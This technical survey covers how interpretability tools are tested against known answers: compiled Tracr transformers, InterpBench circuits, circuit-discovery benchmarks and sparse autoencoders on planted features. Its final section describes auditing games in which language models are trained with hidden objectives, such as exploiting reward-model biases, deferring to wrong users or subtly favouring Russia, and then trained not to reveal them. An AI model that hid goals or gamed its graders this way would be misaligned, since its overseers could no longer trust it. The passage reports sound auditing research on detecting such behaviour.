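The program behind the earlier "xacx" example computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x" in three lines. The first, *is_x = (tokens == "x")*, puts a 1 at each x and a 0 everywhere else. The second, *prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)*, selects, for each position, that position and all the ones before it. The third, *frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)*, averages the 1s and 0s over the selected positions. Tracr compiles the program as follows.

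1. It draws the program as a graph that runs from *tokens* and *indices* to the output, with a node for each operation.
2. It works out which values each variable can take. This is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are both limited. If inputs have at most three tokens, the fraction can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
3. It translates each node separately, turning elementwise operations into MLPs and select-aggregate operations into attention heads. An MLP for categories, such as letters, works as a lookup table. An MLP for numerical values approximates the required function with straight segments.
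4. It assigns these components to layers. Attention and MLP layers have to alternate, and each component has to come after those whose results it uses. Tracr does this by rules of thumb, so the network sometimes has more layers than it needs.
5. It builds the residual stream, giving each variable its own dimensions, which no other variable uses at any layer.
6. It combines the components into weight matrices and sets the size of the network to fit them.

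Before the last step, the network is expressed in an intermediate language called Craft, in which every dimension has a label such as *is_x*. Researchers can use the same labels to read the finished network.

### The input "xacx", layer by layer

The compiled network has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve encode the input's tokens and their positions, along with a constant 1 that some layers need. The other two hold *is_x* and *frac_prevs*.

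The first attention layer and the second MLP do nothing and are there only because Tracr always builds attention layers and MLPs in pairs. The table shows what the other two compute.

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *is_x*, from the first MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Values that the second attention layer averages | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| *frac_prevs*, from the second attention layer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

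To compute an average, the attention head has to give equal weight to the selected positions and almost none to the rest. It first gives each position a score, and then converts the scores to weights:

weight of position j = exp(score of j) / Σₖ exp(score of k).

With Tracr's default settings, a selected position scores 100, an unselected one 0 and the beginning-of-sequence token 50. At the letter c in "xacx", the head selects x, a and c. Since exp(50) is negligible compared with exp(100), each of the three gets a weight of almost exactly 1/3, and the head averages their values of 1, 0 and 0 to get 1/3.

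### What compiled models lack

No part of a compiled network is learned. Its layers are hand-designed matrices, and most of its weights are zero. It also has no layer normalisation, which in ordinary transformers rescales the residual stream before each layer.

Each feature in a compiled network has its own dimensions, whereas trained networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. A tool that examines one dimension at a time could therefore do well on a compiled network and badly on a trained one. RASP programs also give one definite answer for each position, while parts of a language model often just make a word more or less likely. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for an interpretability tool.

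They also tried to make the models more realistic by squeezing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They kept the compiled weights fixed and trained only a matrix W, which compresses whatever a layer writes and expands whatever it reads. If f is the original network, f_W the compressed one, and hᵢ and h_W,ᵢ their outputs at layer i, training minimises the average over inputs x of

loss(f(x), f_W(x)) + Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x) − h_W,ᵢ(x)‖².

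The first term compares the final outputs and the second compares the outputs of every layer. The "x" program worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. With 8 dimensions, most of the variables the program needed still had their own dimension, and the network had dropped the inputs it did not need, which recorded whether a token was a, b or c.

A sorting program showed the limits of this approach. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones was only about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The original network represented each number's place in the sorted order as a row of 0s with a single 1, while the compressed network apparently used the size of a single number. The original program therefore no longer described the compressed network exactly, even though training had penalised differences at every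 layer.

### Training a network to follow a program

Interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts with an untrained network and a program it should follow. Researchers first assign each variable V in the program to a component of the network, Π(V), such as an attention head or an MLP. During training, they copy that component's activations from a run on a source input s into a run on a base input b, the same swap that Méloux and colleagues used as a test.

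Let H(b, V←s) be the program's output on b when V has the value it would have on s. Let L(b, Π(V)←s) be the network's output after the matching swap. The interchange loss is

Σ over b and s of loss(H(b, V←s), L(b, Π(V)←s)).

The training loss is small when swapping the component's activations changes the network's output in the same way that swapping the variable changes the program's output. In the "x" program, suppose the base input is "xacx" and the source input is "caxx". The program normally outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 on the base input. On the source input, *is_x* is 0, 0, 1, 1, and swapping these values into the base run changes the program's output to 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2. Training pushes the network to make the same change when researchers swap in the source activations of the component assigned to *is_x*.

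IIT never intervenes on components that have no assigned variable, so it can't detect when they affect the output. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a network of three nodes, only one of which is supposed to compute the function 3x + 2. Suppose that node does output 3x + 2, but the other two output x and −x, and the network adds up all three. The extra terms cancel, so the network always gives the right answer. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, swapping the assigned node gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which is also what the program gives. The interchange loss is therefore zero. But swapping the node that outputs x gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, when the right answer for the base input is 5.

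### The strict version

Gupta and colleagues added a second loss to prevent this and called the result strict interchange intervention training (SIIT). If U is a component with no assigned variable and y_b is the correct output for the base input, the strictness loss is

Σ over b and s of loss(y_b, L(b, U←s)).

It penalises the network whenever swapping an unassigned component moves the output away from the correct answer. In the example, the network gives 8 instead of 5, so it is penalised. A third loss compares the network's output without any swap to the correct answer.

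The first version of SIIT swapped one unassigned component at a time. This can miss backups, because if two components carry the same information and either is enough, swapping one doesn't change the output. For the models they added later, Gupta and colleagues swapped several unassigned components at once, choosing each with probability one half. They also took a single training step on the sum of the three losses, which made training more stable.

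The strictness loss still allows an unassigned component to contribute a constant. A component that outputs 7 on every input still outputs 7 after any swap, so the loss is zero even if the rest of the network depends on that 7.

### How well do the InterpBench models follow their circuits?

InterpBench is a collection of 86 networks trained with SIIT. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a program compiled with Tracr. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 came from TracrBench, an existing collection. The remaining network performs indirect object identification (IOI), using a simplified version of the circuit that researchers found by hand in GPT-2 small.

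The networks are small, but most have more attention heads than their programs need, usually four per layer, so that a discovery method has some heads to leave out. Gupta and colleagues assigned each head in the compiled model to a random head in the same layer of the new model. They evaluated the IOI model and 16 of the program-based models. They trained those 16 until each passed every interchange and strictness test on a separate set of inputs.

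They then swapped each component's activations and counted how often the output changed. In the 16 models, swapping a component outside the circuit usually never changed the output, and did so at most 9% of the time. Swapping most components inside the circuit changed it every time. In models trained with IIT alone, several components outside the circuit had large effects.

The circuit found by hand in GPT-2 small does much worse on this test. Some heads outside the circuit have larger effects than some inside it. Swapping the first MLP changes the model's output 99.9% of the time, but the reference circuit that Conmy and colleagues used omits this MLP because the original study did not examine that MLP.

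The InterpBench circuits look less complete under other interventions. In some models, replacing activations outside the circuit with zeros (zero ablation) had large effects. In one model, which compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, half of the components outside the circuit each changed the output at least 75% of the time when zeroed. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Constant contributions would explain at least part of the effect, since replacing a constant with zero removes something the network depends on. Yavuz's capital-city neurons behaved the same way.

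Results also worsened when Gupta and colleagues simultaneously replaced everything outside the circuit with averages. The classification models still gave the same answer 63% to 100% of the time. The output of the model trained on the "x" program was never within 0.05 of the right fraction, and was within 0.25 of it 84% of the time. Removing so many components can push activations outside their normal range, but a published circuit in an ordinary language model would look unfaithful if it scored 0% on this kind of test.

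The training therefore establishes only which components carry information that varies with the input, as measured by swaps like those used in training. It does not establish the full circuit, how a component represents its variable, or whether an attention head does its job by choosing where to attend or what to copy. Researchers know all of this for a Tracr model.

### Which discovery methods find the known circuits?

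Gupta and colleagues used the 16 models to compare five methods for finding circuits. One was ACDC, which removes connections one at a time.

Subnetwork probing (SP) trains a mask that specifies which of a model's components to keep. Training favours masks that preserve the model's output while keeping few components. The node version masks heads and MLPs, and the edge version masks individual connections.

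Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster because it estimates the effect of replacing every connection from a single forward and backward pass. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give its score for a connection from component u to component v as

(x_u − x′_u) · ∂M/∂x_v,

where x_u and x′_u are u's activations on the original and the corrupted input, M measures performance on the task, and the gradient shows how sensitive M is to v's input. The estimate is poor if the gradient changes a lot between the two inputs. A variant called EAP-IG, for "integrated gradients", reduces the error by averaging the gradient over several steps between them.

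Each method can return a larger or smaller circuit, so Gupta and colleagues scored each method across all sizes using AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random connection from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

The table compares ACDC with the other methods. The effect size is the probability that ACDC scores higher on a randomly chosen model than the other method scores on a randomly chosen model, so 0.5 means no difference.

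| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size in ACDC's favour |
|---|---|---|
| SP on nodes | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| SP on edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

The result for node-level SP is the clearest improvement on earlier work. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with SP on three circuits found by hand and two Tracr models. ACDC scored higher on some and lower on others, and the scores depended heavily on the choice of corrupted inputs and performance measure. On a larger set of models whose circuits were fixed in advance, ACDC's advantage over node-level SP is too large to be due to chance.

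Gupta and colleagues also conclude that ACDC is significantly better than edge-level SP, but the evidence is weak. The effect size is below 0.56, their threshold for a small effect. They also made ten comparisons between pairs of methods, so a standard correction would require a p-value below 0.005. The paper suggests that ACDC and EAP-IG are equally good because the difference between them was not significant, but 16 models may be too few to reveal a modest difference.

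The ranking may also depend on how the models were made. Their gradients were very small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained them to pass every interchange test. Such small gradients put methods that rely on them, such as SP and EAP, at a disadvantage, although EAP-IG still did well. ACDC did not win on every model, and on one that checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters, every method except EAP beat it.

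### A benchmark with one known circuit

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods mainly on ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Its four tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Its two public leaderboards, one for finding circuits and one for finding variables, use hidden test sets.

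Since nobody knows the correct circuits in these models, MIB scores faithfulness. Let m be the model's preference for the correct answer over the answer to a corrupted version of the input. The score of a circuit C in a network N is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where ∅ means that every component has its activation from the corrupted input. If the full model prefers the correct answer by 4 points, the fully corrupted model prefers the wrong one by 4, and the circuit prefers the correct one by 2, then f is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.75.

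MIB measures f for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, to avoid favouring one size, and plots the results as a curve. The area under the curve shows how well a method finds components that help performance. The area between the curve and 1, called CMD, shows how far the method's circuits differ from the full model in behaviour, so a lower CMD is better.

Mueller and colleagues also trained one model with a known IOI circuit, following InterpBench, and scored the methods on it by AUROC. The table lists these scores beside the CMD scores for IOI in GPT-2 small.

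| Method | AUROC on the known circuit (higher is better) | CMD on GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Exact patching measures the effect that EAP only estimates. It was the most faithful method on GPT-2 small, but on the known circuit it did worse than random scores. Information flow routes, which uses no interventions and looks for components whose output resembles another's input, did poorly on GPT-2 small but matched EAP-IG on the known circuit.

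This comparison involves two different models, so it does not show that the faithful circuits in GPT-2 small are wrong. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have scored lower because it is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples. Exact patching also tests each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when several change together. And one small circuit is a noisy test; random scores got 0.44 on it instead of 0.5. The discrepancy is still a reason to score methods on many known circuits, which MIB doesn't do.

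MIB's other leaderboard ranks methods that locate a variable in a model's activations. One of its hypotheses is that models add two-digit numbers by carrying the 1. If the base input is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, only the base requires a carry, so copying the carry variable from the source should change the answer from 42 to 32. A method gets credit if copying the activations it selected changes the model's answer in the same way.

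Distributed alignment search, which uses the hypothesis to learn directions in the activations, succeeded on 65% of such swaps at the best layer of Llama 3.1 and 35% at the best layer of Gemma 2. Low scores are hard to interpret because the search may have missed the carry variable, or the model may not add this way. Anthropic's tracing of Claude, for example, suggested that it adds differently. In a model built to carry the 1, a low score could only mean that the search had failed.

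Across all tasks, this method did best, and SAE features were no better than the raw dimensions of the activations. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used MIB. Combining several methods and leaving out components with unstable effects improved the circuits. On the variables leaderboard, more flexible non-linear translations of the activations brought large gains. But these gains may not mean that a method has found the model's own variables, since a flexible enough translation can do the computation itself.

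### New tools and a closer look at InterpBench

CircuitKIT, a software library that Seth and colleagues released in 2026, makes it easier to run such comparisons on new data. Its developers have tested six of its thirteen discovery methods on several families of models and the other seven only on IOI in GPT-2. The library also has six standard checks of a circuit, none of which compares the circuit with a known answer. Two measure faithfulness under different interventions. The other four test whether the circuit stays the same when the data are resampled, whether it survives rewording of the prompts, whether it beats random circuits of the same size, and whether it carries over to a related task.

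In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) used known circuits for training as well as testing. They trained a graph neural network, a type of network that takes graphs as input, on models whose circuits are known, and had it predict the circuits of other models. The test models had to differ from the training models, so they checked InterpBench for overlap.

They found that 48 of the 84 program-based models they counted had the same circuits as 8 others, so they set those 48 aside. The circuits repeat partly because many programs in InterpBench apply a single function, such as a sine or a cube, to each number, and one MLP is enough for that. They also left out one model because the released version was defective.

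Making new models was difficult too. Tan and colleagues tried SIIT on 30 more programs, and 21 of the networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs. One of the other programs took too long to compile, which left 8 usable models. A network that doesn't match its program is easy to detect because the program gives the correct output for any input, so researchers can discard the network before anyone uses it as an answer key.

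On 16 test models, the graph network had a median AUROC of 0.946, and an adapted version of PGExplainer, an existing tool for explaining graph networks, had 0.950. EAP-IG had the highest median. But the ranking depended on how Tan and colleagues calculated AUROC. Their main results used circuits of ten fixed sizes. ACDC came first when they instead used every possible cut-off, or every available setting for methods such as ACDC. This is consistent with the InterpBench comparison, which did not show a clear difference between ACDC and EAP-IG.

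A method can also have a high AUROC and still produce a poor circuit. Suppose a model has 262 connections, 15 of them in the true circuit, and a method ranks 15 wrong connections first, then the 15 right ones, then the rest. Its AUROC is 232/247, or about 0.94, but a circuit made from its top 15 connections would be entirely wrong. When Tan and colleagues limited the graph network's circuits to the size of the true ones, a median of 53% of the connections it chose were correct, and it found a median of 46% of the true connections. ACDC and EAP did better on both measures despite slightly lower AUROC scores.

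Tan and colleagues also scored the circuits with MIB's two faithfulness measures. Node-level SP did better than the graph network on both, although the graph network was better at recovering the known circuit. Tan and colleagues explain that part of a network can preserve a behaviour without containing the known circuit's connections. On a language model with no known circuit, researchers would have had only the faithfulness scores, on which node-level SP did better.

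## Do sparse autoencoders find features that were planted?

The networks in InterpBench have known circuits, but their training does not fix how each component represents its variable, so they can't be used to test whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds the right features. Researchers test this with artificial activations instead. They choose a set of directions as features, add them in random combinations, train an SAE on the sums and check whether its dictionary contains the original directions.

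The results depend on the type of SAE. On the same data, one type recovered 99.9% of the planted features and another recovered 3 out of 3,200. The results also depend on how researchers generate the data and what they count as a match.

### The superposition hypothesis

According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features slightly overlapping directions. This would explain why single neurons respond to unrelated concepts. Superposition works only if features are sparse, with few active at once, because active features with overlapping directions interfere with each other.

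Elhage and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2022 and supported it with toy models, which are very small networks trained on invented features. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, rebuilt these models from scratch. The input x is a list of feature values, most of them zero. The network compresses it into a shorter list h and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx, and then x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

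ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, b is a list of learned constants, and each column of W is the direction of one feature.

Two features can share a single dimension if they point in opposite directions, with a positive h representing the first and a negative h the second. Suppose b is zero. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1.0, then h is 1.0 and the network reconstructs both values correctly. If the second is also active, with a value of 0.8, then h is 0.2 and the network reconstructs the values as 0.2 and 0. But if each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only 0.25% of them, so sharing causes little error overall.

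Bal trained a network with 8 dimensions on 32 such features, some of which counted for more in the training loss. The network represented the 22 most important features and dropped the other 10. In networks where all features counted equally and there were at least twice as many features as dimensions, no feature had its own dimension once each was absent from at least 80% of inputs. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) have since derived mathematical bounds on the error of similar networks in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*. This work shows that superposition can arise in training. SAEs rely on the further assumption that language models store their features this way.

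### Activations made from a known dictionary

A toy model learns its own directions. For larger tests, researchers leave out the network and draw the directions f₁, f₂ and so on at random. Each artificial activation is then

x = Σᵢ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ,

where bᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength. The SAE receives only x. Its encoder calculates how much of each dictionary entry x contains, and its decoder adds up the entries' directions in those amounts. Researchers call each entry a latent.

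Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each sample. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active per sample, to match the data. In one version of the data, every feature was equally common. In the other, frequencies ranged from about 6% of samples to about one in 300,000, because the frequencies of features in language models also seem to vary widely.

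They calculated two scores. The first measures reconstruction:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖².

It is 1 if the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. The second measures how close the SAE came to each planted feature:

recovery of fᵢ = max over j of cos(fᵢ, dⱼ),

where dⱼ is the decoder direction of latent j. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counts as recovered if its score is above 0.8, which means that some latent lies within 37 degrees of it.

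### Good reconstruction with few of the features

Korznikov and colleagues compared four architectures. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents in each sample. BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch, so the number can vary between samples. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, so the first few latents must give a rough reconstruction on their own.

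When all features occurred equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAEs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200), although they explained roughly 70% of the variance. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to recover the features, so the problem lay with the other SAEs or their training. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a strict limit on every sample leaves less room for alternative solutions.

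When the planted features occurred at uneven frequencies, each of the four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

Differences in feature frequency help explain how an SAE can reconstruct so much with so few features. The most common features contribute about 20,000 times as much to the average error as the rarest. Under the distribution used here, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. Counting every feature equally therefore makes TopK look worse than weighting features by frequency would, although a rare feature could be the one that matters for safety research.

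### A larger benchmark

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built *SynthSAEBench* to provide artificial data that look more like a language model's activations. The benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. Many features form hierarchies, in which "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and some tend to occur together. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because the researchers expect real models to have more features than any SAE has latents.

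The first score is the average cosine between latents and features, after each latent is paired with a different feature to give the highest total cosine. A second score, F1, measures whether a latent is active when its feature is. The best SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, which reached an F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers reached 0.974, so the SAEs missed information that was present in the activations.

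The benchmark also confirms that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good feature recovery. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time, reconstructed activations best but recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well, because they were exploiting accidental overlaps between directions.

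The two studies disagree about Matryoshka. Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four architectures on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka came last, with an average cosine of 0.309 when 20 latents were active and 0.375 when 100 were. TopK came first, with 0.644 and 0.825. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, and they had changed Matryoshka's training to keep more of its latents in use. The studies also calculated the average cosine differently. Testing on known features therefore may not settle which architecture is best, since the ranking may depend on how each one was trained and scored.

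### Why recovery rates differ

A moderate result can become a failure under a stricter matching rule. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) planted 256 features in 64 dimensions and trained SAEs with the standard penalty on total latent activity. A feature counted as recovered only if it had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. None of 200 SAEs recovered all the features, although their reconstruction was nearly perfect. None of another 3,300 SAEs trained with a faster procedure did either, but a third of those had only 128 latents, too few to recover all 256 features.

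In the SAEs with 512 latents, 3.6% of features met Plascencia's criterion. About 13% qualify if a cosine of 0.90 is enough and features may share a latent. For the same SAEs, the median feature had a best cosine of 0.71.

The number of active latents matters too. Bal trained TopK SAEs on the toy network that represented 22 features and counted a feature as recovered at a cosine of 0.90. The SAEs recovered 11% of the features with 13 active latents and all of them with 4. Only about one of these features is active in a typical input, so 4 is closer to the true number than 13. But the SAEs with 13 active latents had a reconstruction error more than 30 times lower, so anyone choosing by reconstruction error would have picked them.

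| Study | Planted features | Active at once | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 in 100 dimensions | About 20 | Nearest latent has a cosine above 0.8 | 7–9%, or 43% for TopK, with uneven frequencies |
| Plascencia | 256 in 64 dimensions | 4 to 8 | Own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95 | At most 4.6% on average in any setting |
| Bal | 22 in 8 dimensions | About 1 | Nearest latent has a cosine of at least 0.90, in either direction | 11–100% for TopK |
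| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 in 768 dimensions | 34 | Activity of each latent compared with its best-matching feature | F1 of about 0.88 for the best SAEs |

An SAE can also find a feature's direction but fail to detect the feature when it is active, and TopK's 99.9% measures only directions. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, show mathematically that the best solution for a simplified SAE can have exactly the right directions and still give the wrong feature values. For example, two opposed features with values of 1.0 and 0.8 can come out as 0.2 and 0. The paper proves full recovery only when features are so sparse that two are rarely active together.

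Bal found that 2 of the 22 matched latents in a well-trained SAE were never active when their feature was present, as were 17 in a badly trained one. Bal's rule ignores the sign of the cosine, so it can match a latent to a feature when the latent responds only to the opposite feature. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, another study from 2026, uses a stricter rule for its F1 score. It accepts only positive cosines, pairs features and latents one-to-one, and scores the rarest quarter of features separately.

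### Partly random autoencoders on real language models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so in the second half of their study Korznikov and colleagues tested the usual proxy measures instead. They trained SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and compared them with SAEs that had some parts fixed at random values. The partly random SAEs are a null model for the SAE only, since the language model was fully trained.

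One version had a frozen decoder, so its directions stayed random while its encoder learned when to activate each latent. Another had a frozen encoder and a trained decoder. The third had a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random initial directions.

The interpretability test used one language model to describe what activates a latent and another to predict from the description which of 100 text passages would activate it. A frozen version scored 0.87 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90, while guessing scores 0.5. In the probing test, a classifier had to recognise a concept, such as a person's profession, from a single latent. The editing test changed latents to alter one fact and preserve others, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the language spoken in Paris.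 The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

If an SAE with nearly random directions scores 0.87 on interpretability, a score of 0.90 is poor evidence that another SAE has found the model's own directions. The same applies to scores on probing and editing. These results do not show that the trained SAE's directions are wrong, because a test that hardly depends on the directions would give good and bad SAEs similar scores.

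Frozen versions of TopK also scored close to the trained version on Gemma, and Korznikov and colleagues infer from this that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact of the simple set-up. But if these metrics cannot show that an SAE has recovered features, the close scores do not show that the trained TopK failed to recover them.

### How close was the match?

The headline figures use the best frozen version for each test. The frozen decoder came close to the trained SAE on probing but did much worse on editing. The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on editing but fell behind on probing. Across the models and layers tested, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. In two of the three places tested, every version scored about 0.5 on editing, so the editing comparisons there are not very informative.

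The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random, because training can move a latent partway towards a feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to reach a given feature's direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a latent that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction, which is a strong alignment in 2,304 dimensions. When they raised the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with such a feature, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. These losses are small, so the criticism of the metrics largely stands.

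Interpretability scores also depend on which parts of the autoencoder remained trainable. The scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of BatchTopK latents scored above 0.7.

Synthetic data allow a more direct check of the metrics. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench. Their average matched cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, but nearly all scored above 0.99 when a probe had to detect a single planted feature. A harder probing test, using combinations of features, ranked the SAEs much as the true scores did (rank correlation 0.87).

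Another common metric measures how well removing latents eliminates a spurious association, such as one between being a doctor and being male. Chanin built a perfect SAE from 4,096 of the true directions, each active by exactly the right amount. It scored lower on this metric than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

### Replies in defence of SAEs

The synthetic tests may be too hard, which could explain part of the poor results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give an approximation in which a feature's largest overlap with any other grows with √(ln N / D) for N features in D dimensions. On that basis, overlaps in the 100-dimensional data are about two and a half times as large as in SynthSAEBench, which was designed to resemble a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder, but real models have far more dimensions, which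 makes the task easier in this respect. Overlap cannot explain all of the poor results, though, because TopK succeeded on the 100-dimensional data and the other three architectures also did poorly on SynthSAEBench.

SAEs might also fail on language models because real features are not single directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) planted circles, spheres and other shapes instead of single directions, and its SAEs captured them best at an intermediate level of sparsity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs fall short even when every feature is a single direction by construction. They blame current architectures and training methods, and see the shortfall as a reason to improve SAEs.

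SAEs might represent concepts with groups of latents, so Korznikov and colleagues also gave the probe five latents instead of one. The trained SAEs then beat the best frozen version by between 3.0% and 7.9%. They consider this lead small, and note that researchers usually label and edit latents one at a time. They also describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

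The strongest evidence that SAEs learn something real comes from tests with a clearer standard of success. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Makelov and colleagues edited a few latents in GPT-2 small to change which name the model would give in the task with Mary and John. An SAE with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained ones.

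Karvonen and colleagues studied a transformer trained on chess games, where the position of every piece is known. The best SAEs scored 0.48 out of 1 for having latents that identify properties of the board. SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights scored 0.11, and simple classifiers trained with the correct answers scored 0.98. The SAEs had therefore picked up real information about the board, but much less than the network contained. For language models, only proxies for this kind of ground truth are available. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs trained on random and trained language models had similar scores on such proxies.

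## Can auditors find behaviours planted in a language model?

Researchers can plant a behaviour in a language model much as they plant features in artificial activations. In an auditing game, they train the model to have a particular tendency, called a planted behaviour, keep it secret from the auditors, and then check whether the auditors' conclusions match it. Many researchers call the trained model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

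Auditors have found many planted behaviours, but not reliably. In a blind auditing game in 2025, three of four human teams found the planted behaviour. In a later test with 56 models, an AI agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using chat alone and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. How researchers planted the behaviour affected success at least as much as the choice of tool.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

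Marks and colleagues ran the 2025 game at Anthropic, using the variant of Claude that secretly tried to please biased graders. Anthropic explains that the graders were reward models, which are networks that score an assistant's answers during training in place of human raters. Reward models make systematic errors that an assistant can learn to exploit.

Such an objective is harder to identify than a single odd habit. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a text about fictional reward models that favour chocolate in recipes, even where it does not belong. An auditor who noticed only the model's preference for chocolate would have found a symptom. An auditor who identified the objective could explain that preference and predict that the model will have other strange preferences that graders reward.

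The three successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. This suggests that such access helps, but only one team lacked it, and that team could also have failed because of its members' skills or bad luck.

Unlike a person, an AI agent can replay an auditing game without remembering the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent the same challenge, along with tools for chat, data analysis and interpretability. In one example, the agent used interpretability tools to guess that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. The agent won 13% of the time under standard settings, and the success rate was 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of several agents. Pooling can help even if no single agent improves.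 Four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success about 43% of the time, although someone still has to recognise which finding is right.

### Fifty-six models and one investigator

To compare auditing tools on more than one model, Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version defers to users who are wrong. Another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally. Others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, or become much more cheerful as a conversation goes on.

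The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model trains on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it trains on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. Some of the resulting models readily disclosed their behaviour, so the researchers also trained them against revealing it, in a weaker and a stronger version. Fourteen behaviours, two planting methods and two strengths of this extra training make 56 models.

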